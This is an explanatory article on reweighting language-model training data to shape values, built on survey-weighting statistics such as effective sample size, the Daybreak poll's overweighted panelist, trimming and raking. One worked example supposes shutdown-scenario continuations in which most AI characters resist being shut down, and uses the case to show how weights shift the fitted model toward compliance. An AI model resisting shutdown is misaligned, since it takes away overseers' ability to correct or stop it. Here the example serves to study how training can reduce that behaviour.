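# Reweighting training data to shape model values, and the instability of extreme weights

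## What weighting does to a dataset and to the model trained on it

Weighting makes some records in a dataset count more than others. A record's weight is the number that multiplies its contribution to a result, such as the average in an opinion poll or the error that a computer program reduces as it learns from examples. Pollsters give extra weight to the kinds of people their sample has too few of. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can similarly raise the weight of documents in which an AI system behaves well, or lower the weight of harmful ones, hoping that the finished model will reflect the values in the favoured text. Survey statisticians have used weights for over seventy years and know that the main danger is that a few very large weights can make the whole result depend on a handful of records.

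### Three ways to weight an example

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss by changing the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps. The gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step, and a setting called the learning rate scales its length.

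Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, so the model fits the data in the proportions in which they appear. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies this as standard maximum-likelihood estimation. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) notes that many methods of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples, minimise the sum of each token's loss times its weight. These methods differ in how they choose the weights.

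A developer who wants a document to count three times as much can multiply its loss by 3, sample it three times as often during training, or put three copies of it in the training file. All three methods give the same loss on average, but they can produce different models because the individual training steps differ.

Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, started from the principle that an example with weight h should act like h ordinary copies. Multiplying the gradient by h doesn't achieve this, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, but a single large step uses only the initial gradient. Suppose that, in a linear model with squared error, one ordinary step closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the right answer. Thirty ordinary steps on the same example would close 96% of the gap, while one step with the gradient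 multiplied by 30 would overshoot the right answer and double the original error.

Drawing an example more often avoids the oversized step that comes from multiplying its loss. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the two methods on a toy problem with two groups. The groups made up 90% and 10% of the data but 40% and 60% of the population of interest, so the smaller group needed a weight of 6. The loss had two minima, and the deeper one, at 1, was the correct solution. A reweighted run started at 1.1 but soon ended at the wrong minimum, −1. A resampled run started farther away, at 2.0, but moved close to 1 and stayed there. The average gradient was the same in both runs, but under reweighting the smaller group appeared in only one step in ten, with its gradient multiplied by six. According to the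 paper's stability formulas, each step multiplies the expected squared distance from the correct solution by 1.30 under reweighting and by 0.55 under resampling. Language-model training reduces this problem by averaging over many examples at each step, though a rare document with a very large weight can still cause an oversized step.

Weighting individual examples is now an ordinary commercial feature. *Weighted Training*, a documentation page from Fireworks AI, which fine-tunes models for customers, describes a weight field that accepts any number for each example in the company's reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) service. The page suggests 2.0 for the best examples and 0.3 for noisy ones. A weight of zero removes an example's influence, and a negative weight reverses it. Customers can also weight single assistant messages within a conversation, but only with 1 to keep a message or 0 to leave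 it out.

With the logarithmic loss, a negative weight on an example makes the total loss fall as the model gives that example a lower probability, and the total can fall without limit as the probability nears zero. In surveys, adjusting a sample to known totals sometimes produces negative weights as a by-product. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, note that a few of them may do little harm to the estimates, but that users of the data usually reject them because they are hard to interpret. A survey weight is normally read as the number of people a respondent represents, which can't be negative.

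### Weights that correct a sample

The idea that one survey respondent can stand for many people goes back to *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952), whose estimator weights each sampled unit by one divided by its probability of entering the sample. If a town has 9,000 homeowners and 1,000 renters, and a survey interviews one homeowner in 100 and one renter in 10, the sample contains 90 homeowners and 100 renters. Giving each homeowner a weight of 100 and each renter a weight of 10 restores the town's proportions.

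This works because a person with answer y and inclusion probability π contributes y/π when the sample includes them and nothing otherwise, so their average contribution over all possible samples is π × y/π = y. The argument holds for any question on the survey, so one set of weights can serve them all, as Haziza and Beaumont explain. But it requires every member of the population to have some chance of selection, because people who could never be selected are never in the sample to be weighted.

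Machine learning has a more general version, the importance weight. Let p(x) be the probability of an example under the distribution that produced the data, and q(x) its probability under the target distribution, the mix one wants to represent. The importance weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Averaging w(x) times the loss over the data means summing p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × loss, where p(x) cancels to leave the average loss under the target. In the town, renters are 10% of the target and 53% of the sample, so their importance weight is 0.19, while homeowners have a weight of 1.9. The ratio is ten to one, as with the weights of 100 and 10, and only the ratio matters for a weighted average. According to Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, the method is unbiased and behaves well in large samples but is numerically unstable in small ones.

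### Weights that tilt a dataset

In all of this, the target is a real population. A census can count the town's renters, and an election can show how far off a weighted poll was. Developers who weight text to shape a model's values are usually tilting the data toward a population they wish existed.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, reports better-aligned models after adding synthetic documents (texts written by a language model) in which AI systems handle high-stakes situations well. Nobody thinks these additions make the dataset a more accurate picture of the world's writing about AI. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a last resort for when methods that need fewer resources fail, which is to place documents on a map of human values based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. Developers would keep the documents within a chosen distance of the values they want and remove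 some of those that reinforce unwanted values.

Weights that correct a sample can be checked against the population it is meant to represent. If a pollster gives renters too much weight, comparing their weighted share with their actual share of the population reveals the error. Weights that tilt a dataset toward chosen values have no such reference, so no fact makes 3 the right weight for a story about an obedient AI and 5 the wrong one. A developer can test whether the trained model behaves as intended, but that test cannot confirm that the weighted data represent anything.

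What a tilt does to the model is nonetheless easy to calculate. Fix a context x, such as a scenario in which an AI system learns that its operators will shut it down. Let p(y|x) be the share of each continuation y in the data, w(x,y) its weight and m(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. Training minimises

− Σ p(y|x) w(x,y) log m(y|x),

where the sum runs over all continuations and the model's probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one continuation to another cannot lower the loss, so the ratio p(y|x) w(x,y) / m(y|x) must be the same for every continuation. Hence

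m(y|x) = p(y|x) w(x,y) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in 40 of 100 continuations of the shutdown scenario the AI system is aligned and lets the shutdown go ahead, and in the other 60 it resists. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 3 brings their total to 120 out of 180, so the fitted model produces an aligned continuation 67% of the time. The weight triples the odds of an aligned continuation, from 40:60 to 120:60. No weight would help if none of the continuations were aligned, and extreme weights are needed when aligned continuations are rare. If only one in 100 were aligned, a weight of 3 would raise its share to just 3%, and reaching 67% would take a weight of 198.

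A weight that depends only on the context cancels out of the formula. For example, tripling the weight of every document about shutdown, whether the AI system in it complies or resists, leaves the 40:60 split unchanged. Such a weight can still matter for a model too limited to fit every context well, because it determines which contexts the model fits best.

Statisticians have long used the same expression to describe biased samples. Pavithradas and Rajesh (2026), in *How to detect a biased sample using the Rényi divergence measure?*, trace these "weighted distributions" to Ronald Fisher in 1934 and to a general theory by C. R. Rao in 1965. In that work, the weighting is an accident of observation that the analyst wants to detect, as when long objects are more likely than short ones to end up in a sample. Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, apply the weighting on purpose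 with models that generate images and molecules. They first choose a target distribution that scores well, then compute the weights and train on the weighted samples.

Tilts can also compound. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a training method that weights each token by the model's current probability for it. Each full round of training then multiplies the model's probabilities by those in the data again. Suppose the data split two continuations 60:40 and the model starts at 50:50. The more common continuation reaches 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten, and in the limit the rarer one disappears. Each weight is below 1, so modest weights do not prevent extreme results when training applies them repeatedly.

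These results apply to a model that can match any distribution and has reached the minimum of its loss. Real training does not reach that ideal, and in some classifiers the effect of the weights fades as training continues.

### How much data is left after weighting

A weighted dataset holds less information than its length suggests. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much less in the 1960s. Take n records with independent values that all have the same variance σ², and give them fixed weights w. The variance of their weighted mean is

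σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)².

With equal weights this comes to σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same variance, and setting the two expressions equal yields

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The actual sample size divided by the effective one is the design effect from weighting.

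In a dataset of 1,000 documents where 990 have weight 1 and ten have weight 30, the weights add up to 1,290, so the ten documents carry 23% of the total. The squared weights add up to 990 + 9,000 = 9,990. The effective sample size is therefore 1,290² / 9,990, or about 167, and the design effect is 6. Without the ten heavily weighted documents, the effective sample size would be 990.

| Special documents added to 990 ordinary ones | Their share of total weight | Effective sample size |
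|---|---|---|
| 10 with weight 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 with weight 10 | 9% | 597 |
| 10 with weight 30 | 23% | 167 |
| 10 with weight 100 | 50% | 39 |
| 300 different ones with weight 1 | 23% | 1,290 |

In the last row, the special material has the same 23% share with no loss of precision, because it consists of 300 different texts. Copying ten documents 30 times each also produces 1,290 entries, but the effective size is still 167, so counting entries alone does not reveal the loss of precision.

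Weights computed from a score can easily become extreme. Samples are commonly weighted by the exponential of their reward times a constant. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the constant is 5, a sample with reward 1 gets about 148 times the weight of a sample with reward 0. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026), which concerns models that fill in masked tokens, calls this kind of direct reweighting "usually an untenable strategy" because the weights vary too much and the model collapses onto a few outputs. Bobrin and colleagues train directly on such weights and report good results. Their method penalizes departures from the original distribution, and a stronger penalty makes the weights more even, so the two findings may differ mainly because of how strongly each method favors high-reward samples.

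Another remedy is to flatten the weights after computing them. Survey researchers often trim the largest weights, and Kimura and Hino describe raising every importance weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the 1,000-document example, taking square roots reduces the weight of 30 to about 5.5 and raises the effective sample size from 167 to 846. It also cuts the ten documents' share of the total weight from 23% to 5%, so the estimate is steadier but is for a different target distribution than the original weights specified.

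Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being measured. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, showed why this assumption matters for weights that make up for people who do not answer, based on groups such as age bands. When the groups predict who answers but not what they answer, weighting adds variance without removing bias, and Kish's formula is a good guide to the increase. When the groups also predict the answers, weighting can reduce both bias and variance, and very uneven weights can give a more precise estimate than even ones.

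Haziza and Beaumont found a similar dependence for Horvitz–Thompson weights in a simulation with 10,000 samples of 50 units each. Ignoring the weights gave a more accurate estimate of the total, counting both bias and variance, when the correlation between the selection probabilities and the outcome was below 0.4. Using the weights was better at correlations of 0.5 or higher.

Kish's formula assumes that weights are unrelated to the behaviour being measured. Reweighting data to shape values breaks this assumption, because the developer assigns weights according to that behaviour. In the shutdown scenario, the formula gives the 100 continuations an effective sample size of 77. A direct calculation from the variance of the weighted aligned share, treating the 100 as a random sample, gives about 108. The direct figure is higher because the heavily weighted continuations lie closer to the weighted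 average of 67% than the others do, so their large weights multiply small deviations.

Kish's figure is the better guide for traits that merely accompany the aligned behaviour, such as an author's style, a favourite setting or a factual mistake. With ten documents at weight 30, any trait they all share carries 23% of the training weight, and those ten are the dataset's only examples of how an aligned system acts.

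## The 2016 poll moved by one panelist, and how surveys trim large weights

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the University of Southern California (USC) and the Los Angeles Times ran a daily poll, Daybreak, that usually showed Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton, while other national surveys showed Clinton ahead. In October the New York Times journalist Nate Cohn traced part of the difference to one panelist, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who planned to vote for Trump. Cohn's main finding, which the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in the blog post *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (2016), was that in some of the polls this man had as much as 30 times the weight of the average respondent.

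### How far one person could move the result

The poll drew its members from an internet panel that USC had recruited from randomly chosen addresses. According to USC's data documentation (2017), the election panel grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 people, with 1,968 to 3,375 taking part in any one week. Each member had an assigned day of the week to report their percent chance of voting and of choosing each candidate. Every night the pollsters averaged the last seven days of answers, so each answer stayed in the published figures for a week.

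In a week with 2,500 respondents, a person with 30 times the average weight has 30/2,500, or 1.2%, of the total weight. If he is certain to vote for Trump and everyone else splits evenly, he adds 1.2 points to Trump's lead. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC center behind the poll, put the effect on the popular-vote estimate at under one percent, in a statement that Gelman reproduces.

The effect was much larger among black respondents. The weighting gave them 12.8% of the total, so he alone made up about 9% of the group's weight, and 12% in the week with the fewest respondents. That fits Cohn's observation that the panelist was enough to put Trump's support among black voters in double digits. The panelist's large weight also made the whole sample less precise. If the other 2,499 people had equal weights, Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of about 1,880, a quarter less than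 the actual 2,500.

An ordinary poll draws new people each time, so an unusual respondent affects only one sample, whereas a panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Trump's support among black voters rose in the weeks when this man answered and fell when he did not. Any political lean in the panel also stayed in every estimate from July to November, and Cohn noted that the pollsters were stuck with the respondents they had.

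A fixed panel also has advantages. Sam Wang, who ran a poll-tracking site at Princeton, argued in *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* (2016) that asking the same people repeatedly reduces the false swings that appear when one side's supporters become less willing to answer. A constant lean is also easy to subtract from the results. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight treated the poll as leaning six points Republican, as the poll's team recalls in the USC Schaeffer Center's *The Woes of Collecting Public Opinion*. But subtracting a fixed amount cannot remove the effect of a panelist who takes part only in some weeks.

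### Where a weight of 30 comes from

In July 2016, three months before the controversy, the poll's statistician described the method in *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (Meijer, 2016). The pollsters used raking, which adjusts the weights to match one set of population shares, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. They used five sets: race and ethnicity, sex by education, sex by age, household size by income, and vote in the 2012 election.

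Raking multiplies a respondent's weight by one factor for each set of categories, so moderate shortages can combine into an extreme weight. Suppose a sample has a fifth as many men aged 18 to 21 as it should, half as many black respondents, and a third as many people from large low-income households. If these traits are unrelated in the sample, a man with all three gets a weight of 5 × 2 × 3 = 30.

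Narrow groups make such shortages more likely. Men aged 18 to 21 were only 3.5% of adult citizens, and a weekly sample that should have had 88 of them could easily have had 20. Merging them with men aged 22 to 34, for a group of 14.6%, would have spread the extra weight over many more people. But the merged group would have had too few of the youngest men, the error the pollsters wanted to avoid.

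Weighting by past vote did not directly change this panelist's weight. He was too young to vote in 2012, and the 6.9% target for people too young to vote was exactly the sum of the targets for men and women aged 18 to 21. Past-vote weighting could still have raised his weight indirectly. If too many respondents said they had voted for Barack Obama, raking would lower their weights. Many older black respondents would be among them, so the remaining black respondents would need larger weights for the group to reach its 12.8% target.

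Weighting by past vote mattered more for the sample as a whole. Some people claim to have voted for the winner when they did not. The poll gave respondents who reported an Obama vote 27.2% of the total weight. If a tenth of them were wrong, and all real Obama voters remembered correctly, the real ones would get only 24.5%, and the estimate would lean Republican. Meijer countered this worry with evidence from an earlier panel, where over 90% of members' reports in 2012 about their 2008 vote matched what they had said just after the 2008 election. The British polling analyst Matt Singh (2016) criticised the heavy weighting of tiny groups but said past-vote weighting had generally made British polls more accurate.

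Trimming was the last step that could have limited the panelist's weight, but the pollsters left it out. Meijer explained that skipping it would reduce bias, though it might increase the standard errors, and would make the nightly program faster and less likely to fail.

### Why the poll was five points off

The Los Angeles Times answered Cohn the next day in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages*. It accepted that the man had a measurable effect in some weeks, though often less than a point, and pointed to a second young black man on the panel, a strong Clinton supporter, whose large weight moved the result the other way. Removing the past-vote weights changed the result by one to two points in most cases and would have switched the lead from Trump to Clinton three times in 14 weeks. StatsChat, in *Weighting surveys* (2016), also thought that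 Cohn's story exaggerated the man's effect on polling averages, but called the story a great illustration of a subtlety of polling.

The final Daybreak estimate had Trump winning the popular vote by three points, but he lost it by two. A single panelist who moved the margin by about a point could account for at most a fifth of that error, and only if he took part in the final week.

USC's researchers later found a larger cause. Their sample was spread equally across ZIP codes, and because rural ZIP codes have fewer residents, it contained too many rural people. In most years, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017), matching age, race and sex also corrects most of this error. But in 2016 rural white women voted very differently from urban white women, so having the right number of white women was not enough. After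 the researchers added urban and rural shares to the weighting, USC reported, the final estimate changed from a three-point Trump lead to a one-point Clinton lead.

The researchers found that correction after they knew the result, which is a weakness. Before the election, the economist Ernie Tedeschi had already brought the poll into line with the polling average without trimming any weights. He dropped the past-vote weights and changed the source for household income. In Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, Tedeschi conceded that he might have reached the right answer by accident, since anyone can find weights that fit a known outcome. Jill Darling, the survey's director, said in the same article that applying both corrections would have greatly overstated Clinton's support. The two corrections therefore can't both be the full explanation. The rural correction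 is better supported because it fixes a known fault in how USC drew the sample.

Kapteyn defended the untrimmed weights as a way to represent young people and black voters properly. He considered the resulting estimate unbiased, if noisier, and the poll's published confidence bands widened whenever the heavily weighted man took part. Gelman replied that the weighted estimate was not unbiased. The Horvitz–Thompson argument requires known selection probabilities, but raking relies on the assumption that people who answer vote like people who don't, once the chosen characteristics match. That assumption can fail, as it did with the rural voters. The pollsters therefore accepted the extra noise of large weights without getting the unbiased estimate that was supposed to justify it.

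### Cutting off the largest weights

Trimming reduces any weight above a cut-off to the cut-off, then raises the other weights by a common factor to keep the total unchanged. In *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017) review this and the other methods described below, and note that analysts often skip the redistribution.

In the 1,000-document example, cutting the ten weights of 30 to 10 lowers those documents' share of the total weight from 23% to 9% and raises the effective sample size from 167 to 597. Spreading the 200 units of removed weight evenly over the other 990 documents raises each of their weights from 1 to about 1.2 and lowers the ten documents' share to about 8%.

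The simplest way to choose a cut-off is to take a multiple of the average weight, such as three. Another rule comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US programme that tests schoolchildren. It sets the cut-off at

√(c × average squared weight),

where c is a constant that the analyst picks. Trimming lowers the average squared weight and hence the cut-off, so the analyst repeats the calculation until no weight exceeds the limit. With c = 10, the first cut-off in the document example is almost exactly 10. The second is 4.5, the third is 3.4, and the process settles at 3.3.

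| Rule | Final weight of the ten documents | Their share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 30 | 23% | 167 |
| Cut-off of 10 | 10 | 9% | 597 |
| Cut-off of 10, with redistribution | 10 | 8% | 685 |
| Three times the average weight, with redistribution | 3.9 | 3% | 961 |
| NAEP rule with c = 10, repeated | 3.3 | 3% | 952 |

The last two rules nearly restore the full sample size but remove most of the emphasis the weights were meant to add. Neither rule depends on what the documents contain. NCES, the US statistics agency that runs NAEP, acknowledges in *School and Student Weight Trimming Adjustments for the 2014 Assessment* that trimming adds some bias, and presumes that the reduction in variance more than makes up for it.

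In the late 1980s the statistician Frank Potter proposed two ways to make the choice of cut-off less arbitrary. The first uses only the weights. It fits a probability distribution to them, trims those in the top 1% of that distribution, and repeats this about ten times, so that it reduces only weights that seem improbably large compared with the others. The second chooses the cut-off with the smallest estimated mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

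Estimating the bias is the hard part, because nobody knows the true value. Potter compared the trimmed estimate T with the untrimmed Horvitz–Thompson estimate H, which is unbiased. On average, T − H equals the bias of trimming. Its square is too large, though, because it also contains random variation equal to var(T) + var(H) − 2 cov(H, T). Subtracting var(H) and adding back 2 cov(H, T) leaves the squared bias plus the variance of T:

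estimated mean squared error = (T − H)² − var(H) + 2 cov(H, T).

An analyst computes this for a range of cut-offs and keeps the cut-off that gives the lowest value. But the method depends on H, which is least reliable when the weights are extreme and analysts are most tempted to trim them.

### When trimming reduces the error

To see the trade-off in the document example, suppose we want to estimate the weighted share of documents with some yes/no trait, such as being written in the first person, and the trait has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. With the original weights, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/167 = 0.00150. Cutting the weights of 30 to 10 lowers it to 0.25/597 = 0.00042, a reduction of 0.00108.

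Trimming also introduces bias. It moves 14 percentage points of the total weight from the ten documents to the others, which shifts the estimate by 0.14 times the difference between the two groups. Trimming reduces the mean squared error only if the square of that shift is below 0.00108, that is, if the groups differ by less than about 23 points.

The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) for four sizes of difference. It also shows the weight that an analyst who knew the difference would assign to the ten documents to minimise that error.

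| Difference between the groups | Typical error at weight 30 | Typical error at weight 10 | Best weight | Typical error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.9 points | 2.0 points | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 10 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points | 8 | 2.5 points |
| 20 points | 3.9 points | 3.5 points | 17 | 3.2 points |
| 40 points | 3.9 points | 6.0 points | 25 | 3.6 points |

The right cut-off therefore depends on the question. In the same dataset, equal weights could be best when the trait is sentence length, and almost no trimming could be best when it is the attitude of an AI character. A survey with hundreds of questions would need hundreds of cut-offs, and its users would lose the convenience of a single set of weights. The right cut-off also depends on sample size. With ten times as many documents in the same proportions, the variances shrink by a factor of ten while the bias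 stays the same, so the break-even difference falls from 23 points to about 7.

A developer who gives ten documents a weight of 30 because they show an AI system behaving well faces an extreme version of this. If all ten have that trait and none of the others do, the groups differ by 100 percentage points and the trait doesn't vary within either group. Trimming then doesn't reduce the variance in the trait and just lowers its share from 23% to 9%. The only benefit is that other traits the ten documents happen to share lose the same amount of influence.

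### Basu's elephant

Large weights are harmless when they belong to units with small values. If the values are exactly proportional to the selection probabilities, every sampled unit adds the same amount to a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and any sample of a given size produces the correct total however uneven the weights are. A business survey comes close to this when it selects firms in proportion to their number of employees and collects data on their payrolls, because the small firms that get large weights also have small payrolls.

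Debabrata Basu, an Indian statistician, described the opposite case in 1971. A circus owner wants to know the combined body weight of 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply the result by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they agree to give Sambo a 99 in 100 chance and each of the other elephants a 1 in 4,900 chance. They draw Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's body weight, barely more than one elephant's. If they had drawn Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's body weight.

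If every elephant weighed 4 tonnes, the true total would be 200 tonnes. The method gives 4.04 tonnes in 99% of draws and 19,600 tonnes in the other 1%. These average to exactly 200, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single draw gives a total close to the true one. This happens because the selection probabilities differ enormously and are unrelated to the elephants' sizes.

The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek published a remedy in a comment on Basu's paper. His estimator divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, then multiplies by the number of units in the population. With one elephant in the sample, its sampling weight cancels and the estimate is 50 times Sambo's body weight, as the owner wanted. Weighted averages in polls and model training usually divide by the sum of the weights too. This prevents absurd totals, but a heavily weighted record can still dominate the average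 when the sample has more than one unit.

### Trimming by influence and smoothing with a model

Since the damage comes from the weight and the value together, some methods trim their product. Winsorizing limits how much any unit may contribute. Suppose a firm has a weight of 50 and sales of $4 million, so it adds $200 million to the estimated total. A limit of $100 million effectively reduces its weight to 25. A firm with the same weight but sales of $100,000 adds only $5 million and keeps its full weight.

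Strict winsorizing can push a weight below 1, so that a firm no longer fully represents itself. A modified version keeps a weight of 1 intact and reduces only the remaining 49, which gives the first firm a weight of 25.5. Chen and colleagues also describe a harsher practice at statistical agencies, which is to reduce an influential unit's weight to 1 and spread the rest over the other units. They warn that this tends to cause large biases.

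A related approach measures each unit's influence as the average error of the estimate across samples that include the unit. A unit that is certain to be in the sample has no influence, however large its value. In 2013, Beaumont, Haziza and Ruiz-Gazen published a robust estimator that subtracts the average of the largest and smallest estimated influences in the sample from the original estimate.

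Other methods replace the cut-off with a statistical model. In 2008 Jean-François Beaumont proposed predicting each unit's weight from its survey answers and using the prediction in place of the weight. This keeps only the variation in the weights that the answers predict. The weights all become equal if the answers carry no information about them, and stay the same if the answers predict them perfectly.

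Models can also smooth the answers of small groups. A common version estimates each group's average as a compromise between the group's own data and the average of the whole sample. The group's own data get a share of

n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is the number of respondents in the group, σ² the variance within groups and τ² the variance between group averages. Take a yes/no question with σ² = 0.25, and suppose that group averages typically differ by 10 points, so τ² = 0.01. The ratio σ²/τ² is then 25. A group with 100 respondents keeps 80% of its own average. A group with a single respondent keeps 4%, so one young Trump supporter could hardly decide the estimate for everyone like him.

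Weight pooling, which Michael Elliott and Roderick Little developed in 2000, treats the cut-off as unknown. It considers different ways of merging neighbouring weight groups, computes how probable each is given the data, and averages the resulting estimates. The method acts like strong trimming when the heavily weighted groups answer like the others, because merging them is then probable, and leaves the weights mostly alone when they answer differently.

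Gelman's proposal for the Daybreak poll is a method of the same kind. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) fits a regression that predicts the vote from characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age and education. It then averages the predictions, weighting each type of person by their share of the population. A single respondent influences several coefficients but doesn't dominate any of them. The drawback is that each question needs its own model. Gelman also acknowledged that MRP can't correct a panel that has more Trump supporters than its demographics would predict, so a model that used only sex, ethnicity, age and education would also have missed the excess of rural voters.

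### Trimming in simulations and in a mental health survey

Chen and colleagues compared ten estimators in 23 artificial populations of 20,000 members each. They drew samples of 200, with each member's chance of selection proportional to a size variable. They varied how uneven the sizes were, how the outcome depended on size, and the share of outliers, from none to 5%. Their trimmed estimator was a Hájek average with a cut-off of three times the mean weight.

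Trimming performed well when the outcome was unrelated to the selection probabilities, and in a population close to the one that suits Hájek's estimator but with added outliers. In most other populations it did worse than the best methods, because it shifted weight toward large units that differed from small ones. The most accurate method overall predicted the outcome from the selection probability with a flexible curve and allowed the scatter around the curve to vary. A regression estimator came close. It adjusted the estimate using the known population total of the size variable and limited the effect of influential units.

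The curve method also produced the most reliable intervals. It had poor coverage or overly wide intervals in only five of the 23 populations, compared with ten for the untrimmed Hájek estimator. Four of those five populations contained outliers. In some populations only one unit in 200 was an outlier, so about 37% of samples contained none. An estimate from such a sample can be too low and its interval misleadingly narrow, and adjusting the weights cannot add the missing outliers.

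One test on real data used a sample of 200 schools, drawn with probability proportional to enrolment from 7,171 Texas public schools. Across all 7,171, an average of 325 pupils per school received free lunches. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate was 321, and the curve method gave 323. The trimmed estimate was 375, with a 95% interval of 338 to 412 that missed the true figure. The untrimmed Hájek estimate was already 372, so most of this error did not come from trimming. Hájek's estimator divides by the sum of the sample's weights, which was only 86% of the actual number of schools, so the estimate was too high. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate stayed close to the true figure because free lunches rise roughly in proportion to enrolment, which is the case where uneven weights do no harm.

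Chen and colleagues recommend looking for extreme weights, and checking how the outcome relates to the selection probabilities before choosing an estimator. They found that trimming seldom dealt effectively with unusual outcome values. They acknowledge that their simulations are limited, because the variable that determined selection was also the only one available for prediction, and because they chose some populations to favour or handicap particular estimators. The results are therefore better evidence of when each method fails than of how often it would fail in practice.

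The first round of the National Comorbidity Survey, a large US study of mental disorders, ran from 1990 to 1992. Little, Lewitzky and Heeringa (1997) found that its weights had only modest effects on the estimated rates of disorders but greatly increased the variance unless they were trimmed. *Design and field procedures in the US National Comorbidity Survey Replication*, the report on a later supplement of about 10,000 adolescents, also found that modest trimming meaningfully reduced the mean squared error.

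The adult survey of 2001 to 2003, with 9,282 interviews, gave the opposite result. In *The US National Comorbidity Survey Replication (NCS-R)*, Kessler, Berglund and colleagues tested ten levels of trimming, evening out the weights among the highest and lowest 1% to 10% of respondents. They used a formula algebraically equivalent to Potter's and estimated its variances by leaving out one part of the sample at a time. Every level of trimming increased the mean squared error. With the untrimmed error set at 100, it rose to 101.3 at the mildest setting and 114.4 at the worst. The variance never fell by more than 2.5%, while the squared bias rose to about 14. The researchers left the final weights untrimmed.

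Part of the explanation is that they had already removed the most extreme values at earlier steps. They adjusted everyone from a household with three or more eligible adults in the same way, so a person from a household of eight did not get a weight of 8, and they evened out the top and bottom 2% of the nonresponse weights. The remaining differences in weight were also related to the outcome. Because the survey usually interviewed one person per household, people living alone were more likely to be selected and so had smaller weights. They also had higher rates of four of the five disorders examined, so making the weights more equal would have given them too much influence and overstated how common those disorders were.

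## Matching known totals, and the 2021 vaccine surveys that stayed wrong

Raking, the method behind the Daybreak poll's large weights, is a form of calibration. Calibration adjusts a sample's weights as little as possible so that weighted totals match totals known from a census or another outside source. Deville and Särndal (1990) worked out the general method in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* and published it as a journal article in 1992.

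### The closest weights that match

Each respondent has a starting weight d, usually one divided by their probability of selection, and a list x of known characteristics, written as ones and zeros (for example, 1 for being over 60). Calibration looks for new weights w that stay as close as possible to the starting ones while satisfying

sum of w × x over the sample = total of x in the population.

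"Close" needs a definition. If the distance for each person is (w − d)²/d, minimising the sum of the distances gives

w = d × (1 + λ·x),

where λ holds one number for each known total, and the matching condition determines those numbers. If the totals cover age and sex, the method multiplies each starting weight by 1 plus an amount for the person's age group plus an amount for their sex. Some of the resulting weights can be negative.

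A distance based on w log(w/d) gives w = d × exp(λ·x) instead. The corrections for age and sex now multiply each other, so weights stay positive. This is raking, whose step-by-step procedure dates from a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan. Deville and Särndal warned that raking can produce extremely large weights. They also found that in fairly large samples the choice of distance hardly changes the variance of the estimates, even when it changes individual weights considerably. They concluded that statisticians could choose a distance mainly by looking at the weights it produces, for instance at their range.

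They also offered versions that keep every new weight between L and U times the starting one. Because these limits apply during the calculation, the totals still match, whereas trimming the weights afterward disturbs the match. If the limits are too tight, however, no set of weights can satisfy them and also match the totals.

### Two raters who stand for sixty people

Suppose a developer pays 1,000 people to rate a model's answers, and 50 of them come from a group that makes up 20% of the target public. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and everyone else gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. These weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 679.

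Now suppose that people over 60 are 30% of the public but only 100 of the raters, and two of those 100 belong to the underrepresented group. Adjusting the weights to match one total moves the other away from its target, but by less with each cycle of raking.

| Step | Group, over 60 (2 raters) | Group, 60 or under (48) | Others, over 60 (98) | Others, 60 or under (852) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
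| Match group | 4 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Match age | 13.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Match group again | 15.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| Both match | 15.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.62 |

The two older members of the group receive both corrections, so they end up with 15.5 times the average weight. If the developer also knows that older members of the group make up 6% of the public, it can match every combination of group and age directly, a method statisticians call cell weighting or poststratification. The two raters then stand for 60 people in every 1,000, at a weight of 30 each.

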